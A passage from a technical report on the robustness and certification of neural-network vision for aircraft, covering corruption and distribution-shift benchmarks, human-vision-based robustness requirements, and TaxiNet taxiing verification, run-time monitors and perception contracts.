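The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values, multiplied by 100. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better. ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, scored 76.7. It did relatively well under changed brightness (57) and fog (66) but badly under a blur that imitates frosted glass (89).

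An mCE of 76.7 looks like progress in robustness, but a network can get a lower mCE simply by being better on clean images. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each network's error rate on clean images before dividing:

Relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σ [A(s, c) − A(clean)]

By this measure ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. Together, the two scores imply that corruption raised AlexNet's error rate from 43.5% to roughly 77% and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to roughly 59%. ResNet-50 was much more accurate with and without corruption, but it lost about as many percentage points. Some larger designs did better, including ResNeXt-101, whose relative score of 80 means that it lost less accuracy than AlexNet and also started from a higher level.

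An mCE can't be converted into an error rate in service. It weights every corruption and severity equally, but an aircraft may meet haze every week and never meet frosted glass. A certifier would need the 75 separate error rates, weighted by how often each condition occurs. The fog in ImageNet-C is also generated by an algorithm and may not resemble the fog at a particular airport.

### New hospitals, cameras and regions

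*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that occur in actual use. The table gives its results for five kinds of image. Each row compares a conventionally trained network's performance on familiar and shifted data, and the measures differ between rows.

| Task | What changes | Measure | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
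| Name animals in photos from automatic wildlife cameras | Camera | F1 score, averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Classify land use from satellites | Years, region | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Find heads of wheat in field photos | Place and time | Average accuracy across places and times | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Identify the altered gene in cell images | Laboratory batch | Accuracy | 39.8% | 29.9% |

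(The F1 score combines missed animals and false alarms in a single number.)

A network may score worse on images from a new place because the place is unfamiliar or because the images are harder. If wheat grows more densely in North America than in Europe, for example, a network trained on European fields may do badly there, but so would one trained in North America. Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second network on a mixture that included images from the new places, and tested both networks on the same new images. The wheat, satellite and cell figures come from this comparison. For the hospitals and wildlife cameras, they compared one network's scores on different images, so some of the gap could in principle be a difference in difficulty.

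Shifts can also compound. In the satellite data, the difference in accuracy between regions appeared only when the images also came from later years than the training data. A landing system tested at new airports in good light and at familiar airports in low sun might do worse at a new airport in low sun than it did in either test.

Koh and colleagues chose the WILDS datasets because accuracy dropped on them, and left out others where it did not, including one on recognising objects from cars in different locations, so WILDS is not a random sample of shifts. The table shows that a change of camera can lower a network's accuracy by 16 points and a change of hospital by 23, but not how often such changes cause drops that large.

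Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods meant to reduce the drop in accuracy. On the tissue slides, all three did worse on average than ordinary training, with accuracies of 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4% at the new hospital.

### Ten manipulations at ten strengths

To measure how steeply accuracy falls, Lohn tested five standard networks, without retraining them, on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs altered in ten ways: three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, darkening, brightening, one large black patch, and many small patches. He applied each alteration at ten strengths, from one that a person would just notice to one at which a person could usually still recognise the object.

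Accuracy mostly declined gradually, though the shape of the decline varied. Under Gaussian blur, it fell in nearly a straight line and then levelled off well above chance. Many small patches, which resemble falling snow, reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering the same area. When Lohn darkened or brightened the images, the two oldest designs, VGG-16 and VGG-19, lost comparatively little accuracy, while Inception did badly.

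### The accuracy line

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses invented numbers to show why it can be hard to say which of two networks is more robust. One network scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on shifted images, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second network is more accurate on both tests, but its accuracy falls by 14 points, compared with five for the first.

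Their answer is to compare each network with others of the same standard accuracy. They plot many ordinary networks, with standard accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other, and fit a line. Effective robustness is a network's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy that the line predicts:

ρ = (shifted accuracy) − β(standard accuracy)

where β is the fitted line. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues give the approximate line

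new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The network ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the original test. The line predicts a score of 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7% on the new test, and ResNet-152 scored 67.0%, so its effective robustness was only 0.3 points. A network that scored 78.3% on the original test and 72.0% on the new one would have an effective robustness of 5.3 points, and one that scored 78.3% on both would have 11.6 points.

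Taori and colleagues measured 204 ImageNet networks, including 86 that their developers had tried to make robust. Hardly any had much effective robustness on natural shifts, meaning new, unaltered photographs. Robustness to artificial corruptions rarely carried over to natural shifts, so good results on simulated haze may not be enough to clear a camera system for real haze.

Effective robustness can be misleading on its own. In a test that counted the worst answer among neighbouring video frames, some networks trained to resist deliberate attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But for one common design, this training lowered accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points compared with normal training. The networks did better than their standard accuracy predicted, but the training had lowered standard accuracy so much that they still did worse than normally trained ones.

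Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models to test how general such lines are. R², the usual measure of fit, is 1 when every point lies exactly on the line. It was 0.996 for ImageNetV2, 0.984 for the satellite images in WILDS and 0.990 for artificial fog on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Old and new kinds of model lay on the same line. Training a model for longer, or on more images of the same kind, almost always moved it along that line.

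The lines are straightest when accuracy is on a probit scale, which replaces each percentage with the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% about 2). Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Suppose each image has a difficulty and each network has a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them through a bell curve. If the difficulties in a test set also follow a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

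probit(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

A different test set has a different μ and σ, but the network's skill s stays the same. On this scale, both accuracies are linear in s, so each is linear in the other. Recht and colleagues don't claim this is the true explanation, and real difficulty is unlikely to be one number. The assumption would fail if two networks disagreed about which images are hard.

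### Where the line breaks

The line fails completely on the tissue slides, so a developer can't count on measuring it once for each kind of shift and then using it to predict any new network's loss. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new one. The hospitals differ largely in how they stain and photograph the tissue. Since some models lost nothing, the new slides can't have been much harder in themselves. The in-distribution test did not indicate which models would fail. Altering the training images more aggressively narrowed the spread but did not remove it.

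Random noise on CIFAR-10 is another exception, with an R² of 0.44. Miller and colleagues suspected that the structure of the noise was the cause. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, while ordinary random noise changes each pixel independently. The noise therefore adds variation that clean photographs barely contain, and models that perform equally well on clean photographs may differ in how much that variation affects them. When the researchers gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93.

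Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data, combined with features irrelevant to the right answer, can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse out of distribution. In that case, a developer who picked the model with the best score on the usual test would get one that performs worse on shifted data.

### Large pretrained networks

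Since about 2020, the usual way to get above the line has been to train a network on a larger and more varied collection of data (pretraining) and then train it further on the task (fine-tuning). Taori and colleagues found that training on more data was the only measure that helped on several natural shifts, and that the gains were small. A network trained on one billion Instagram pictures had 1.5 points of effective robustness, and one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had slightly less than zero.

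Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy on both familiar and shifted data. On satellite images, the fine-tuned models followed the same line relating the two accuracies as models trained from scratch, but on wildlife photographs they followed a different one. The researchers guess that ImageNet's many camera angles help with a new wildlife camera but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead. By that reasoning, ordinary web photographs might help a runway detector less than their number suggests, because few show a runway from the approach path.

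Miller and colleagues also tested CLIP, an early vision-language model, which learns from pictures paired with text and can classify images from a written description of each category. Without fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, it scored only slightly above the line on a re-collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set. They cite parallel work in which pretrained models gained accuracy during fine-tuning but lost effective robustness. This is a concern for aviation, where a general model would almost certainly need fine-tuning to locate a runway's corners to within a pixel or two.

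A broader comparison comes from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, which funded a Stanford laboratory to test more than 500 models on animal, cancer and satellite images. The laboratory scored each model on five things:

- accuracy on data like the training data;
- accuracy on somewhat different data, such as scans from another hospital's machine;
- ability to recognise inputs unlike anything in training, such as a new type of tumour;
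- how well the model's stated confidence matched how often it was right;
- resistance to deliberately altered inputs.

Almost every change to the training improved only one of the five measures. For example, adding edited copies of the training images improved performance on somewhat different data but did not clearly improve the confidence estimates or the ability to recognize unfamiliar inputs. Pretraining was the main exception. It raised the combined score by more than 10%, though it slightly lowered accuracy on familiar data. Pretraining on images together with text worked best.

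CSET concludes that improving one of the five measures might not improve real-world performance, which none of them captures directly. It advises regulators against writing a single test for "reliability". That advice seems right for a landing system, which might stay accurate in haze and still report high confidence on the few images it gets wrong.

None of these scores comes from a large vision-language model of 2026. The older trend lines can't predict how such a model would score either, because they came mostly from networks trained on a single, known dataset. When a model is trained on a large part of the web, it is hard to say which images are out-of-distribution, and the training data may include the public benchmark images.

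### Is a network brittle if its accuracy falls slowly?

Lohn concludes from his curves that networks are less brittle than their critics believe. He argues that accuracy declines smoothly as images get worse, and at a rate sometimes comparable to people's. He did not test people on his images, but he cites an earlier comparison in which people did better than networks on most image manipulations. He also discusses a speech recogniser, Deep Speech 2. On clean recordings of people reading aloud, it got 5.15% of words wrong and human listeners got 5.83% wrong. On recordings with real background noise, it got 21.59% wrong and listeners got 11.84% wrong. The recogniser's error rate rose by about 16 percentage points and the listeners' by about six, so calling the two declines comparable is generous.

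The evidence for sharp failures comes from other kinds of test. On the tissue slides, a change of hospital cut some models' accuracy from 95% to about 50%, no better than guessing. Hendrycks and Dietterich enlarged or shrank photographs in tiny steps and found that a ResNet-18 network's predicted class changed between consecutive frames 15.6% of the time. An approaching runway grows in the image in much the same way, although a detector with one category can change its output in fewer ways than a classifier with 1,000.

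These results don't contradict Lohn's, because his curves are averages over 1,000 photographs. A network might classify each photograph correctly up to some level of haze and wrongly beyond it. If those levels are spread evenly from light to thick haze, average accuracy falls in a straight line, even though the network fails abruptly on each photograph. An aircraft on approach is comparable to a single photograph, because its camera sees one runway in one kind of haze for several minutes.

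A gradual fall in average accuracy is still useful because it lets engineers test at a few levels of haze and estimate the error rate in between. It also makes it worthwhile to set a visibility limit with some margin. The idea of a gradual fall doesn't apply to a new hospital or a new airport, because that kind of change has no scale of severity.

Even a gradual decline in accuracy can far exceed the error rates aviation allows. For a camera taking ten images a second, the loosest aviation target is one error in 36 million images if every error counts as a failure. A network that met this target in clear air but lost one percentage point of accuracy in light haze would make 360,000 errors in the same number of images. That loss would be barely visible on Lohn's graphs. With 1,000 photographs, the smallest change he could detect was a tenth of a percentage point, so a rise in the error rate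 from one in a million to one in 10,000 would probably not have shown up.

Extending the probit line through the ImageNetV2 results for AlexNet and ResNet-152 gives a rough idea of what a mild shift might do to such a network. For an error rate of one in 36 million on the original photographs, the line predicts about one error in 1.9 million on the new ones. That is roughly 19 times as many errors, even though ImageNetV2 was designed to avoid a shift. The extrapolation goes far beyond any data and shouldn't be taken as a forecast, but it suggests that a certifier should measure the degradation of a very reliable network by the factor by which errors multiply, rather than in percentage points.

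## Human vision as the standard for robustness requirements

A benchmark measures how much accuracy a network loses in haze, but someone still has to decide how thick the haze must be before that loss is acceptable. Engineers normally take such limits from a specification, but perception networks rarely have one. Engineers train these networks on examples because nobody can describe what a pedestrian looks like in terms that a program could check. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) note in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* that people don't even agree on what counts as a pedestrian.

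They avoid the problem by specifying how the network should respond when an image changes. The network should not make errors because of changes that a person could easily cope with. Some outputs should stay the same, and others should change to match the image. For example, if a pedestrian moves to the left, the box around them should move too, but the label should still be "pedestrian".

Hu and colleagues tested YOLO v4, a widely used object detector, on a street photograph with added noise. The noise was too faint for people to see, according to a standard formula for visibility. The detector then labelled a sign as a traffic light and found a car that it had missed in the original photograph.

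Haze and frost visibly change an image, so a requirement for them must set a limit on how much change the network has to withstand. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) found such limits by experiment in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*.

### Measuring a visible change

The study began with CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 ways in which lighting, air, objects or the camera can interfere with computer vision. It kept the 954 entries that a change to a single image could represent, which excluded every hazard that involves time. Two software libraries provided 50 image transformations, of which 45 matched a hazard on the list and 31 could vary continuously in strength. The experiment used eight of these: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and two kinds of colour change.

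A transformation's own setting is a poor measure of its effect. Brightening a dark photograph may make a car easier to see, while the same setting applied to a bright photograph may wash the car out. Hu and colleagues therefore measure the visual change, Δv, between an original image x and its altered copy x′:

Δv(x, x′) = 0 if people cannot see the change or it improves the image

Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise

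Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an established formula for estimating how much of the information a person could extract from the original image remains in the copy. A Δv of 0 means no information is lost, and a Δv of 1 means none is left.

Calculating Δv requires the unaltered image. That image is available when a computer adds the frost, but a camera flying through real fog captures no clear picture of the same view. Engineers therefore can't readily calculate Δv for the images that a landing system receives in service.

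### The human tolerance experiment

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then chose "car" or "not car". A noise pattern shown between images limited further processing in the brain. For each transformation, the researchers drew 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs from ImageNet and had five people judge each image, which gave 80,000 answers in total. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

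The researchers then grouped the altered images into intervals by Δv and looked for the limit for correct answers, t_c, where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. They found a second limit, t_p, in the same way, using how often people's answers for the altered image matched their answers for the original.

| Transformation | Limit for correct answers (t_c) | Limit for unchanged answers (t_p) |
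|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Red, green and blue levels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the brightness limits are 0.80 and 0.86.)

People tolerated blur up to a Δv of 0.98 but colour jitter only up to 0.48, so the same Δv can be easy under one transformation and hard under another. The limits also depend on the images. When Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, the limit for frost dropped from 0.84 to 0.61. Within one collection, random subsets containing 60% of the images produced much the same curves. Runway images differ from both collections, so a landing system would need its own experiment, preferably with pilots.

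### Correctness-preservation and prediction-preservation

Write f for the network, f\* for the correct answers, P(X) for the distribution of original images and P(T, t) for the distribution of images altered by transformation T with Δv no greater than t. The correctness-preservation requirement is

m(f, f\*, P(T, t_c)) ≥ m(f, f\*, P(X))

where m is a measure of performance, such as accuracy. Within the range that people tolerate, the network must do at least as well on altered images as on originals. For frost, its accuracy must not fall as long as Δv is at most 0.84.

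The prediction-preservation requirement is

s(f, P(T, t_p)) ≥ s(f, P(T, ε))

where s is the share of altered images that get the same answer from the network as their originals, and ε is a very small visual change. The network must be as consistent over the whole tolerated range as it is on barely altered images. This requirement needs no correct labels, so engineers can check it on any footage they have.

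Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference between the correctness and prediction requirements with three photographs and six brightened copies. The network ResNet-50 was right about one of the three originals and two of the six copies. Its accuracy was one third on both sets, so it met the correctness requirement. It kept its original answer for all three of the least brightened copies but for only five of the six copies overall, so it failed the prediction requirement.

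### Thirteen networks

None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met either requirement with 95% confidence. The losses were small for the six trained on ImageNet. Under frost, for example, ResNet-50's accuracy at recognising cars fell from 99.57% to 99.07%. Some of the seven CIFAR-10 networks did much worse. The accuracy of one, RLAT, fell from 99.36% to 91.33% when the contrast changed.

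Every network failed partly because the statistical test is stricter for networks than for people. People count as tolerating a change until their accuracy drops significantly, whereas a network passes only if there is 95% confidence that its accuracy has not dropped at all. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 lost 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. It failed because the true loss could have been larger, but it would have passed under the rule for people because a loss of that size is not significant. Even a network that lost nothing would usually fail. Requiring evidence that a network's accuracy has not dropped makes sense for safety, but it makes the networks' failures weak evidence that people see better.

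The tests exposed a weakness that an ordinary benchmark had missed. CIFAR-10-C, the small-photograph counterpart of ImageNet-C, uses five fixed strengths of each corruption, and for JPEG compression these cover only part of the range people tolerate. RLAT was the most accurate of the seven networks on the benchmark's JPEG images, at 99.1%, but it came fifth, at 94.4%, on images drawn from the full range.

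Hu and colleagues also report that a variant of RLAT kept a high accuracy under JPEG compression but gave inconsistent answers, a problem detectable only with the prediction requirement. Their figures don't quite support this. The variant was right on 99.4% of originals and 96.6% of altered images. If the only answers are "car" and "not car", every changed answer means an error either before or after, so the share of changed answers can't exceed the two error rates combined, which is 4%. The reported share is 6.35%. Among the ImageNet networks, prediction-preservation scores under Gaussian noise differed by little more than a tenth of a point, well within the uncertainty, so they don't reliably rank the networks.

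### Later work on the full range of change

The Toronto group later ran a larger experiment with 7,718 participants, 14 corruptions and 16 categories of object. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, dropped the single limit and compared people with networks at every level of Δv. Robustness is then the average accuracy over the whole range,

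R = ∫₀¹ a(v) dv

where a(v) is the accuracy at visual change v. They divide people's lead over a network by people's own R and subtract the result from 1. A score of 1 means that the network at least matches people at every level.

None of the 21 networks matched people's accuracy across the full range, and the gap was widest for blur. Under Gaussian noise, the best three did beat people once Δv passed 0.85, where human accuracy falls quickly. Further training on about 12,000 images drawn from the wider range raised a standard ResNet-50's score under frost from 0.52 to 0.69.

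People coped equally well with Gaussian and uniform noise, which look much alike, so one human experiment can set the limit for several similar transformations, which saves money. Engineers still have to test the network on each transformation, because most networks came closer to human performance under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise.

A landing system has to locate a runway as well as recognise it. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extend the method to object detectors by splitting the task:

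precision of detection = precision of locating × precision of classifying what was located

Locating and classifying each have their own requirement, and a detector that meets both also meets the requirement for the whole task. In a test on finding people in photographs, two detectors had the same overall score of 0.39, but one satisfied the locating requirement to a degree of 0.77 and the classifying requirement to 0.84, while the other reached 0.81 and 0.73. For a runway detector with a single category, the locating score matters more. However, the human data for this extension cover only artificial frost and brightness changes, according to the project's page *Human Experiment*.

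Others have used expert judgement to set the range of disturbances. *VerifIoU* (2024) requires a runway detector to keep finding the runway and drawing a tight box around it under any disturbance that experts consider plausible. This approach takes much less work than an experiment and can cover conditions specific to flying, but the limit depends on which experts the developer asks.

Neither the 2022 nor the 2024 study covers rotated or enlarged objects, because VIF suits local changes such as blur and noise but not geometric changes. *ContextShift* (2026) suggests that this gap matters. In its tests, detectors reported about 30% fewer objects per image when objects were rotated in place, at the same size, compared with 9% fewer when objects were only moved. The detectors mostly missed objects rather than misidentifying them. A runway looks rotated from a banking aircraft, and pilots still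 recognise it easily.

### People fail in fog too

Human vision may be too low a standard in some conditions. Pilots can't see a runway through thick fog, so a network that only matched them would be useless where an airline would most want it. Hu and colleagues treat the human range as a minimum, and a regulator could still require more under their method. Neither experiment included fog, so the minimum for fog is still unmeasured.

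Treating the human range separately is still useful in practice, because within it a pilot looking out of the window can notice that the system has picked the wrong runway. A network that operates outside that range needs stronger evidence of its reliability or an independent source of guidance, since a pilot relying on sight can't catch the error there.

A more serious problem is that the experiments understate what people can do. In practice, they test "if a human can see it" by whether a paid volunteer can see it in a fifth of a second. Shen and colleagues defend the short exposure as fair to the networks because it limits the brain's chance to reprocess the picture. That may be fair for comparing two kinds of vision, but a pilot watches the runway grow for several minutes, knows from the chart where it should be, and may recognise it in haze where someone shown a single frame could not.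 A regulator deciding whether a camera can take over the pilot's task should compare it with the pilot's full ability, which would mean showing video to trained crews.

### Several changes at once, and the missing failure rate

Real conditions also occur in combination, such as haze with low sun and a dirty lens, but the experiments applied only one transformation at a time. Engineers could calculate Δv for a combination, but they wouldn't know what limit to apply, because the limits for single transformations range from 0.48 to 0.98. Measuring every pair of the 31 suitable transformations would take 465 experiments and, at 5,000 answers each on altered images, about 2.3 million answers. Grouping similar transformations or testing only the combinations that occur at the airports in question would reduce this considerably.

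Even a complete set of limits would define where a network must work but not how often it may fail there. Both requirements compare a network with itself, so even if ResNet-50 lost no accuracy under frost, it would still be wrong about one image in 233. At ten images a second, that is an error every 23 seconds, far more often than aviation's failure rates allow. The human data can't supply a target either, because even if all 5,000 answers for a transformation had been correct, they would show only that people err less than about once in 1,700 images.

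A regulator would therefore have to set the failure rate separately and use the human limits to decide where it applies. Lohn proposed a tolerable failure rate for each degree of departure from the training data, but had no scale for measuring departure. Δv could provide separate scales for simulated haze, blur and noise, but not one for an unfamiliar airport.

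## A camera that steers a taxiing aircraft

A limit on haze or blur applies to a single image, but an aircraft that steers by camera acts on thousands of images in a row. Each steering command also changes the next image. Several research groups have studied this loop with TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps keep an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway or runway.

### The steering loop

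A camera on the right wing points forwards. From each image, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres (the cross-track error, p) and the angle between its nose and the centreline (the heading error, θ). A controller that uses no machine learning converts these two estimates into a steering angle. The aircraft moves, the camera takes a picture from the new position, and the cycle repeats.

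Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, describe the loop for a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan with three equations:

steering angle = −0.74 × (estimated p) − 0.44 × (estimated θ)

new p = p + vΔt · sin θ

new θ = θ + (v/L)Δt · tan(steering angle)

Here v is the taxi speed (5 metres per second), L is the distance between the front and back wheels (5 metres) and Δt is the time between updates. Positive values are to the right, and angles in the first equation are in degrees. The controller uses the estimates, but the aircraft moves from its true position.

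A network error becomes a system failure only when the aircraft strays too far from the centreline, and studies set different limits. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) allows 2 metres. Other studies count only departures from the pavement, 8 or 10 metres from the centre. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) connects the two kinds of limit by describing how hidden centreline markings can lead to too large an offset, which can lead to the aircraft running off the side.

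### One bad frame and a steady bias

Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, and the camera takes ten images a second. In one frame the network places the aircraft 10 metres too far right, at the edge of the runway. The controller steers 7.4 degrees left for a tenth of a second, which turns the aircraft by 0.74 degrees. The next estimate is correct, so the controller begins to steer back. The aircraft drifts about 10 centimetres to the left over the next four seconds and then returns.

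If the network estimates the aircraft's position as 2 metres too far right in every frame, the controller steers left until the estimated offset is zero, which leaves the aircraft 2 metres left of the centreline. The table gives the aircraft's distance from the centreline in each case, calculated from the equations above.

| Time after the first error | One frame wrong by 10 m | Every frame wrong by 2 m |
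|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| 5 seconds | 0.10 m | 0.78 m |
| 10 seconds | 0.05 m | 1.58 m |
| 20 seconds | less than 0.01 m | 2.00 m |

With the small, steady error, the aircraft exceeds Boeing's 1.5-metre limit after about nine seconds and stays outside it. A steady error in the heading estimate has a similar effect. If the network always reports a heading 5 degrees too high, the aircraft settles about 3 metres from the centreline.

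Errors that vary randomly from frame to frame mostly cancel. If each estimate of p had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the aircraft would wander by only about 17 centimetres (one standard deviation). Low sun or a dirty lens may well cause a steady error in one direction, which is dangerous because it does not cancel. A harmless network and a dangerous one can therefore have the same average error per image.

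### Trained in the morning, used in the afternoon

A team at Collins Aerospace judged that nobody could yet verify such a network well enough, so it built a surrounding system that would stay safe if the network failed. The slides *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describe the demonstration. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's offset without using the network: one from GPS velocity, one from inertial sensors, and one by finding the centreline in the camera image with conventional edge and pattern detection. Software selects the most reliable estimate at each moment and predicts where the aircraft would stop if it braked. If that position is unsafe, the software slows or stops the aircraft. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate. A fourth monitor checks whether the images resemble the training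 data, which helps the aircraft resume normal taxiing after a brief problem.

The team deliberately trained networks badly to produce unsafe behaviour. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at 16:00, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

The demonstration shows that the design can work when the time of day changes, but not how often it does. Cofer doesn't report the number of runs, missed failures or unnecessary stops, or any results for rain or fog. Fog could blind both the network and the camera-based monitor, but it wouldn't affect GPS or the inertial sensors. The design also benefits from being able to stop the aircraft, a fallback that isn't available during landing.

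### A generated image in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues wanted a guarantee that covered every path the aircraft might take, including untested ones. Software can prove limits on a small network's output for a specified range of inputs, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixels look like a runway.

They solved this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks are trained against each other: a generator that produces images and a discriminator that classifies images as real or generated. Here the generator takes four numbers, which are the aircraft's cross-track error, its heading error, and two random values that account for details such as how much of a centreline dash is in view. It produces a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, the size the steering network uses. Joining the generator to the steering network gives a single function from four numbers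 to a steering command, which is simple enough to check.

Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they calculated the lowest and highest steering angles that any generated image could cause, then used the motion equations to find every cell the aircraft could enter next. By repeating this step, they proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error would stay on it. From headings within 10 degrees of the centreline, every path reached a small region near the centre within 16 seconds. The analysis was inconclusive for an aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, which probably has no time to turn.

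This method covers steady bias, where the network errs in the same direction throughout, because it allows for the worst possible command in every cell at every step.

However, the guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 flight simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of runway at Grant County International Airport. They left other weather and times of day to future work, so their proof doesn't cover the kind of change that Cofer's team used to make its networks fail. They checked how closely the generator could reproduce each of its training images, and the worst match shifted the runway's edge line only slightly, but they didn't make this comparison with new images. They also had to restrict the two random values, because extreme ones produced images with visible defects.

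### From error rates to the chance of leaving the taxiway

A worst-case proof gives no probability, and aviation sets its limits as rates. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated a probability by replacing the camera and network with a table of measured errors. Boeing supplied 11,108 test images. The researchers sorted positions into five bands across the taxiway and headings into three, then counted how often TaxiNet's estimate fell in each band. The results for heading were:

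| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet wrongly put it in the "left" band about 14 times as often as in the "right" band.

A probabilistic model checker then follows every possible sequence of estimates, commands and movements, and adds up the probabilities of those that end in failure. Failure means going more than 8 metres from the centreline or turning more than 35 degrees away from it. If the aircraft starts on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the model gives a 27% chance of a command to steer right, mostly because the network sometimes puts the heading in the "left" band. That command leaves the aircraft right of centre and pointing right, where there is a 3.7% chance of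 another command to steer right, which would take it past the heading limit. The chance of failing in this way within two commands is therefore 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%. Within four commands, the aircraft has a 2.2% chance of leaving the taxiway and a 2.9% chance of turning too far.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that checks the network's internal signals for patterns that had accompanied large errors on other images. If an image produces one of these patterns, the system discards it and takes another. About 82% of images passed, and the heading estimates on those were 76% accurate, compared with 70% without the guard. Over four commands, the guard roughly halves both risks, to 1.1% and 1.3%.

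These percentages can't be converted into failures per flight hour because the model assigns no duration to a command. A single command can also move the simulated aircraft a whole band sideways, so it can leave the taxiway quickly. Comparing the figures with and without the guard is more informative than either figure alone.

Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, represented by the test images. They don't separate the error rates by light or weather, so the study can't show how a change in either would affect them. The model also draws each estimate independently of the previous ones, which may make the guard look better than it is. The system aborts after ten rejected images in a row, and the chance of that in the model is 0.179^10, or about three in 100 million, but lasting glare would make it far more likely.

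None of these three studies reports how its system performs under all the conditions that *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) lists for autonomous taxiing, including night, rain, low visibility and crosswinds.

### Perception contracts

Engineers can also start from the safety requirement and calculate how large an error the rest of the system can tolerate. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) does this for TaxiNet. The method uses the requirement and the conventional components to derive conditions on the network's estimates, without examining the network.

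A perception contract combines such a requirement with measurements of the actual network. For each true state x of the aircraft (its position, heading and so on), the contract specifies a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. It must meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every environment covered, the network's estimate for state x lies in M(x).
- Correctness: if the controller receives any estimates from these sets, the aircraft stays within its safe region.

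Conformance and correctness together imply that the aircraft is safe. A larger M(x) makes conformance easier and correctness harder. For a taxiing aircraft, M(x) could be large near the centreline but would have to be small near the edge, where there is little room for a wrong turn.

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) constructed a perception contract for a simulated landing. The aircraft approaches from 2.3 kilometres away on a three-degree slope. A network locates known points on the runway, and software uses them to compute the aircraft's position. The safe region is a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point, and an aircraft that leaves them must abandon the approach.

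The researchers varied the brightness of the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2, where 1.0 is normal, and the angle of the sun relative to the runway from about −6 to 34 degrees. They sampled aircraft states and lighting conditions at random and recorded the estimates. For each state, they then fitted a centre and a radius so that the resulting set would contain the required share of estimates. They wanted the true share to be at least 90%, with a margin of 1 percentage point and a 0.1% risk of being wrong. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples:

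n = ln(1/0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 34,500

They used 40,000. Next, they calculated every position the aircraft could reach if the controller received any estimate in the sets. If some of those positions lay outside the boxes, they removed the lighting conditions with the largest errors, divided the starting positions into smaller groups and tried again. After 12 rounds, every reachable position was inside the boxes, and the contract contained 92.4% of the sampled estimates.

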